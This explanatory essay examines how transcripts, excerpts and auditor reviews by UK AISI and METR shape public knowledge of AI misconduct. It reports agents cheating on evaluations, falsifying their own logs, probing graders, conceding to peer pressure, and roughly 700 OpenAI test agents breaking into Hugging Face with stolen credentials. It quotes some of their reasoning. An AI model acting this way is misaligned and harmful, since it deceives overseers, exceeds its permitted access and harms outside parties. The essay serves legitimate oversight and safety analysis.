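An agent on a long task regularly summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the attack. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 additions.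 When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the belief that the maintainer was invented cannot be the whole explanation. Mythos 5's reasons for that belief were also often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instructions file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Even Anthropic, which could examine how it had trained the model, found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

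Often there was no such reasoning to examine. Depending on the model, the chain of thought contained reasoning about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model went on to attack. A reader might wrongly take its absence from the other runs as a sign of innocence.

### Models that suspect a test

Many published transcripts come from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that researchers had found by mid-2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. In 96% of runs in a UK AISI test late in 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading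 its chain of thought.

The 96% figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, even if it wasn't sure. It may also miss runs in which the model recognised the test but didn't write that down. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

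Authentic outputs can mislead when a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected something like this when Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models in their replays, since it also wrote more often that the test might be about its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the outcome. The problem is unlikely to go away with newer versions. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

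But awareness can also make a model look worse. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work, taken from anonymised records of the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language report, gives the results:

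| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that it was in a test | 57.0% to 83.7% of cases | 4.6% to 23.5% of cases |
| Model respected the warning | Less often, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points | More often |

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately and had just six models, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the test is still useful for comparing models.

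A test transcript can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, so readers cannot correct for it by assuming that the real model is worse. They also cannot dismiss bad conduct just because the model wrote that everything was simulated. Models sometimes write this in real use, and Mythos 5 wrote it about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model writes this.

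Publishers could at least state how recognisable a test was. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for measuring this in any test built on Inspect, a widely used testing framework.

### Who does the reading

UK AISI's review covered 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Even if the average were only 5,000, the collection would total 32 million words, and reading it at an ordinary pace would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Almost everyone who hears about such a collection will hear about it from someone who has chosen which parts to present.

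Journalists select the most newsworthy lines from raw outputs. UK AISI's technical report on the July incident included passages of Mythos 5's reasoning, and iTnews quoted one in which the model judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quoted another, in which the model wrote that "the consequences are genuine". On their own, these lines suggest that the model knew what it was doing. Both articles add that it wavered or decided that its targets were part of the test, but someone who saw only a screenshot of the quotation would miss this context. UK AISI wrote at the time that its analysis of what the agent believed "presents a mixed picture".

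Some of the reasoning in that report was not in the model's own words. According to Obsolete, an AI model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused to continue at one point because the content was about deceiving people, and its refusal appeared in the record instead. Readers therefore can't assume that everything presented as reasoning is raw output. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this problem in their later study by using the unsummarised text and labelling it as such.

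Retelling can also distort events. In a passage about the July incident, Kumari writes that Mythos 5 carried on even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. That detail comes from the simulated replays, in which the researchers had added this information. Mythos 5 also behaved badly in the original incident, but nobody had told it this about its target.

Excerpts that spread widely are often funny. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes one of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which an agent correctly listed some large lakes but could not provide the required citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited itself. The anecdote is easy to remember but does not show how common such behaviour is. UK AISI also had a funny excerpt, in which a model resigned from a hacking exercise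 in a letter that began "My dearest friend". That excerpt was representative of the model, but the institute had to count messages to establish this. It found emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of the model's messages, and no emotional writing from any other model.

An AI model can read transcripts instead of a person. UK AISI had GPT-4.1 label messages one at a time, because it was less reliable when given whole transcripts. Searching 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30, so searching all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,000, which is cheap for an institute. But staff only spot-checked the labels, and the scan did not cover the models' reasoning.

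The choice of AI reader can also affect the finding. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that invited the model to agree with someone, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A member of the public who pastes a transcript into a chatbot and asks what happened gets only one such reading.

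Readers of published raw outputs still depend on an interpreter in practice, although publication is meant to make one unnecessary. They usually don't know who that interpreter is. An auditor puts its name to a judgement and can be questioned about its methods, whereas the person who cropped a screenshot often can't be. Readers of an AI summary may not know which model wrote it or what instructions it had.

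The remaining advantage of a fuller record is that readers can check it and catch the mistake. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short account of its review for general readers, describes one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts and another that set off policy warnings in 30%. In the full study, which the institute also published, both figures belong to the same model, B5. The short account also omits B4's refusals, the most serious fault in the results.

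## What does an auditor's summary leave out or change?

Readers could catch the mistakes in UK AISI's short account because the institute also published the full study. Most audit summaries have no fuller public version to compare them with. The auditor decides what counts as a success, which questions to ask and which findings to mention, and these decisions can distort what the public learns even if the auditor is honest and nobody is paying for a good result. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. This makes its work a good place to look for such distortions.

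### One test, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers time human experts on a range of tasks, treating longer tasks as harder, and then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The original version combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Some take a software developer only a few seconds, while others are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

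The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that anyone can safely give the model a five-hour job.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a harder problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

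| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The estimates range from about a day and a half to almost seven weeks of working time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by only about half when METR removed the model's shortcuts.

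Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a flaw. If the model could have solved the task honestly, marking the run as a failure understates its ability. Marking it as a success credits the model with solving a problem when it may only have found the answer. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

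Someone who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that the model had cheated at a record rate, or that a different marking rule would have multiplied the figure by more than twenty. The confidence interval would not reveal this either, since it stops at 40 hours and both of the other estimates are higher. It accounts for chance in the data, but not for disagreement about what counts as a success. Someone who saw only "over 270 hours" might think that OpenAI had made an enormous leap.

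METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A journalist who quoted a time horizon as the reason for this conclusion would have misreported METR's reasoning.

With the transcripts, outsiders could have marked the runs themselves. This would have been especially useful here because METR believes the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

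METR also had to judge what the misconduct implied about danger, and found the evidence partly reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that since OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, it would probably also notice a model that systematically sought power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

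This argument is reasonable, but catching a model that cheats clumsily is weak evidence that a company would catch one that cheats carefully. Anyone with the incident records could judge how clumsy the model had been, but the public has only METR's description of the misconduct as fairly overt, in a post that needed OpenAI's approval.

### Questions fixed in advance

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out that May, covers four companies instead of one model: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents at work inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to run the project, later described its frustrations on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Together, the two accounts give the procedure:

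1. METR worked out the structure of the argument it wanted to make about risk, then wrote a questionnaire to get the facts that the argument needed.
2. METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up the chain, and lawyers and communications staff looked at them before METR received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response".
3. Each company also gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and METR ran its own tests.
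4. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. A company could remove or anonymise anything about itself. Until it approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without any public notice.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could suggest corrections but had no right to approve or block it.

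The public report opens with a redaction summary stating that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR decided what was important and admits that this was subjective. The companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not flag every removal. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each omission is easy to defend, but together they make the companies look somewhat better than they did to METR. Readers also can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

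The procedure was also slow. The assessment covered the four weeks to March 16, but the report did not come out until May 19. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

Cotra's main criticism is of the limits on what METR could ask. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to make public was closely connected to the risk of misalignment, and the connection had to be obvious at a glance. It could ask about dangers it had already thought of, such as whether any model could reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, instead of English. All four companies said no. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed a risk that nobody at METR had considered.

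A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" An owner who doesn't know about an unlocked door can truthfully say no. If METR had asked Anthropic in July 2026 whether it knew of a fourth break-in by its models, the honest answer would have been no, because staff did not find it until August.

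Confidentiality made the problem worse. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the companies had finished their redactions, the group could talk to a wider range of peers, and those conversations produced many new considerations and framings. By then METR had already collected its evidence and written its private reports. Scientists normally want their colleagues' objections while they can still act on them. Cotra would prefer total research transparency, under which outsiders could see almost everything that a company's own researchers see.

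This criticism deserves a lot of weight because it comes from someone who helped run the project, but fixed questions have advantages. METR could put the same questions to four companies and compare the answers. Companies may also be more willing to take part when they know what an auditor will ask.

METR's tests of the models were less restricted than its questions to the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions eight open-ended challenges for the agents, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. An agent could easily do something unexpected in those. Cotra's objection applies mostly to what METR learned about training, internal use and safeguards. The public can't learn much about these topics from transcripts either.

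### Marking the developer's own argument

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic has written about its own models. Anthropic argues in the reports that a risk is low, and METR judges whether the evidence and reasoning support that conclusion. Readers get both the argument and an expert's objections, which is more than they get from a system card.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot report, Anthropic considered nine ways that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could help cause a catastrophe through sabotage, such as inserting hidden flaws into code or poisoning the training data of their successors. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team and some sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

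METR then assessed 16 claims separately, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. Where applicable, it rated the clarity of the evidence and the quality of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex schemes. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a model can be both capable and gullible.

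Anthropic and METR had a more serious dispute over whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Anthropic said it couldn't do so reliably on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that a model might act on a simple bad motive without writing anything down, so the tests could miss "instinctual" misaligned reasoning.

METR made two more reviews in the spring of 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6. They make clear how much a bare verdict can hide:

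| Review | Where METR agreed | What METR disputed | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | The risk is very low | How far Anthropic could rule out hidden reasoning | Whether training had made it hard for the model to underperform deliberately on complex tasks |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The risk is very low but not negligible | Whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough | Whether the tests had missed more misconduct |
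| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | The risk is very low | Whether Anthropic's report supported that conclusion | Whether AI could add to the danger by speeding up research before it fully automated it |

The May review is the clearest case. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, and cited a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

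"METR agrees that the risk is very low" and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate" would both be accurate headlines for this review. A company would naturally quote the first and a critic the second. Readers need both findings to understand that Anthropic may have been right about the risk even though its evidence didn't show it. The miscounted answer is a minor mistake, but anyone could catch it by checking the individual answers, which almost nobody could do from a total.

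In March, METR (2026) also based its conclusion partly on what had happened since Opus 4.6 was released. It had noticed some minor misconduct that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and worried that the model had recognised that it was being tested. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

An auditor can't account for evidence the developer hasn't found yet, however carefully it reads the developer's report. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 probably happened before METR wrote its review, but Anthropic discovered it only later. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened in testing rather than in public use.

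Readers also can't fully check METR's view that the 2025 report's conclusions extended to Opus 4.1, because that view depended on information Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR published its checklist of questions for Anthropic but could not publish the answers. It did say that the redactions were small, that the public text marked where each one was, and that only those about the training and the differences between models mattered to its assessment, but readers have to take its word for this.

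A review can also make a developer's work look better than it originally was. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by improving its report, and some of the issues in the published version were new. The public got a better report, but the final review mentions the earlier problems only in a footnote. In spring 2026, METR instead published separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and recommended reading its review of the original.

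The same combination of doubt and agreement recurred in October, when METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### What summaries do better

An auditor's summary can be more informative than any selection of transcripts in some ways, most obviously about how often a behavior occurs. METR had checked for cheating across whole sets of runs and many models, so it could report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other public models.

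Auditors can also supply context that raw material lacks. METR spent about eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In informal Slack polls, some staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A screenshot of those polls would have spread quickly, but METR treated them as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

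METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is much more likely to be right than the figure of 12 times.

An auditor can also compare companies, whereas no company can publish its competitors' internal records. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR collected incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests, then charted them by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. Readers can use the chart to see whether a shocking incident is typical or extreme. METR could have compared the companies further, but it deliberately avoided inviting striking comparisons of their abilities or safety, and it didn't rank the four companies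 by how careful they were.

An audit's greatest advantage is that it can draw on evidence the public will never see. In its study of Anthropic, METR had scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores made that hard to believe. METR also had information that no transcript of a model at work would have contained, which let it confidently rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic had been increasing its training compute faster than before.

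The public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Checking matters because even METR found the evidence hard to interpret. It saw no significant bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next year, but it was not confident in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

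Even a heavily redacted audit can correct a company's public account. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's twofold estimate does not directly contradict this, because it came two months later and compared Anthropic's progress with its own past, not with a company working without AI. But after reading the public and private versions of the August report and other internal data, METR concluded in November that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could state the size of the understatement.

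## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about both channels?

OpenAI and three outside investigators each published an account of the attack on Hugging Face on August 26, 2026. The investigators, who had spent six days at OpenAI, were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Both accounts include excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so readers could compare what OpenAI chose to publish with what it let the investigators publish.

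### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag, a piece of text that proves the break-in. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. METR cites the test makers' estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer.

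From July 7, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, each supposedly alone and without internet access. But they shared a service for installing software, and on July 8 an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used it to leave a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

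The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would also read their transcripts to see how they got the flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. Some turned to Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked.

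On July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 agents had joined the attack by the time Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

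### Seven questions

On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behavior and publish their findings along with the scope and terms of their work. They had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
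5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their conduct?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question is fair and its answer is useful, since the impossible tasks clearly pushed agents towards cheating, but it is also a question a company would want an investigator to ask.

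The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

OpenAI set the start date at June 26, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the software service, and the end date at July 13, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. These limits are reasonable for an inquiry into that attack alone, but they excluded the weeks from May onwards when agents had begun leaving each other messages during training. They also excluded the week after July 13, which ended with agents gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. In practice, nearly everything the investigators read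 came from a single week.

The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it ruled out replays like those UK AISI and Anthropic ran with Mythos 5. The investigators could report the reasons agents had written down, but they couldn't test whether those reasons explained the attack. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data, though they could request more of it, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

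OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It returned comments or redactions on four drafts. Its cuts included details of how the main model had been trained, the exact lengths of the transcripts and part of one agent's name. METR attached a redaction summary statement, as it had to its Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI also gave feedback unrelated to secrecy, and METR revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

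OpenAI read METR's drafts and drew on them for its own report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report until it was published.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was for two days of work. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the final day, they also received the full contents of the board, which came to about 1.2 million entries because the agents had split their files into many pieces.

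OpenAI's staff had picked these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a natural way to begin an investigation, but transcripts chosen this way cannot be used to estimate what share of the agents attacked. Nobody yet knew how many attackers the search had missed.

On August 3, the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take substantial time. To measure the gap, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board during a second visit, on August 5 and 6, and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of those.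 OpenAI later found the authors of six.

The investigators reported this problem in their next draft. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, the set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from the two models that week that mentioned the message board's location. The investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts. When they traced another 100 random messages, they could identify the author of 99, and they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

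The additional transcripts changed the findings considerably. A count of attackers based on the earlier set could not have exceeded 285. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They had also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also discovered on this visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records.

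If METR had published after the first visit, every sentence might have been accurate, but the public would still have missed most of this. The investigators deserve credit for testing whether their evidence was complete, and OpenAI deserves credit for confirming an unwelcome result and supplying what was missing. The investigators could run this test only because they had a second record, the message board, to compare with the transcripts. An auditor who receives transcripts from ordinary tests, in which each agent works alone, usually has no such record.

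The figure of 700 attackers soon reached the press. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously thought one or two agents were involved. The article also described the attack as lasting six days, roughly how long the agents had been using the board. By METR's timeline, the break-in itself lasted from July 11 to July 13.

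### Thirty quotations

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, and used angle brackets inside them to mark words whose meaning they were unsure of.

OpenAI's own post, published the same day, quotes at least a dozen lines of reasoning. One of them appears to be a passage that METR had to paraphrase. In it, an agent considers doing some research that would help another agent but not itself:

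| The agent's words, from OpenAI | The paraphrase, from METR |
|---|---|
| "Could inspect commit history around fix for adjacent dangerous bugs, help peer." | "inspect the history surrounding the fix for related dangerous bugs to help another agent" |
| "But our task doesn't benefit." | "This would not directly benefit my task" |
| "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." | "it might free other agents' time and they could find a generally useful approach" |

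The paraphrase is careful, keeps the main point, and is much easier to read. But it changes "collective" to "other agents" and "our task" to "my task". Someone studying whether the agents treated themselves as a group would want the original words, even if "our" turned out to be just a habit of the model's. The last line of the original also doesn't make clear who would free whose time. The paraphrase gives only one reading, so someone who had only the paraphrase wouldn't know the original was ambiguous.

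OpenAI was willing to print this passage, so it can hardly have been a trade secret. The limit allowed METR to quote only thirty excerpts, so the investigators had to save them for the passages they considered most important, while OpenAI could quote as many as it liked.

Readers lost the most when passages were ambiguous. In one, an agent reasoned about whether a newly developed method of falsifying records could fool the grader. The investigators did not include this passage among their thirty, and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it without sounding more precise than they could be. They could say only that the agent seemed uncertain. With the original wording, other researchers could have tried to work out what it meant.

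The excerpts METR quoted are often dramatic. When one agent found the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A reader later asked whether such emotional language was typical. One of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but that they had been more likely to look at moments when agents made large advances and had not studied emotional language systematically. Agents that spent days without making progress presumably wrote duller things, and the public saw little of that writing.

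A newspaper could also give opposite impressions of the agents' ethics, depending on which excerpt it quoted. One agent identified the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR's statistics show which was more typical. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried. Thirty or even a hundred excerpts could not have established how common each response was.

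### An unreliable record and an unreliable reader

The agents had falsified some records in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had occasionally reset.

Agents had tampered with the log of their actions, which people usually trust more than a model's own account of its reasons. A scan for attempts to doctor the chain of thought found none. The investigators weren't sure why the agents left their reasoning alone. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so they had not learned to guard against a grader reading them.

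The investigators also had far more text than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, the collection would total about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis.

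GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice of reader because it was the other model in the attack, responsible for about 5% of the agents. One of its analysis agents also left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, some only after a while, and expected that they had missed others.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the investigators asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too serious, because the other attackers had approved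 it on the message board.

This bias affects some findings more than others. The investigators can check a count of messages in other ways. But on the fifth question, about concealment, the finding that agents only rarely and weakly reasoned about hiding from humans, as opposed to automated checks, came from a model inclined to read the agents charitably. OpenAI's researchers had a similar impression, which supports the finding a little, but METR rightly warned that its scans could have missed much clearer cases. METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it, though it saw no sign of this.

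The investigators thought that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no team could have done the work in six days without AI. Publishing all 1,300 transcripts would not have solved this problem, because outsiders would also have needed AI to read them. They could, however, have used a model that had not taken part in the attack.

### What each report left out

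OpenAI published a long technical report as well as its shorter post. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that the long report had less technical detail than Hugging Face's own account of the attack. But it covers much that METR could not:

| | OpenAI's technical report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 pages | 91 pages |
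| Period | April to July | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
| Number of agents in the attack | Not given | About 700 |
| Agents' reasoning, word for word | None | Thirty excerpts |
| Agents' instructions | Not given | Summarised |
| How training contributed | Covered | Out of scope |
| Warnings that staff missed | Covered | Out of scope |
| Planned improvements | Covered at length | Out of scope |

Neither report includes the exact instructions, which a reader needs to judge how far the agents departed from their task. METR states that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail otherwise. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not respond when asked about the missing prompt, and that its technical report lacked the agents' messages that staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The technical report does quote one short request for a file, but its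 other example of a message is hypothetical.

The most damaging facts about OpenAI are in the company's own report, and nobody could have learned them from METR. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a group of ExploitGym agents communicating the same way, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the software service. Staff rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these failures its headline.

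So a company's account of itself isn't always flattering. But no outsider had checked OpenAI's explanation that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood the message board or its importance. An investigator would have wanted to know why they hadn't, given that their colleagues had identified the board eight days earlier.

OpenAI's reassurances were also unchecked. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says the instructions and software used in its products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. CyberScoop quoted the second claim from a passage that refers to ChatGPT. A later passage in the same report seems to give the same result, but it describes the experiments as preliminary and attributes the improvement to the setup for Codex,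 OpenAI's programming tool. An auditor would probably have asked which passage was right.

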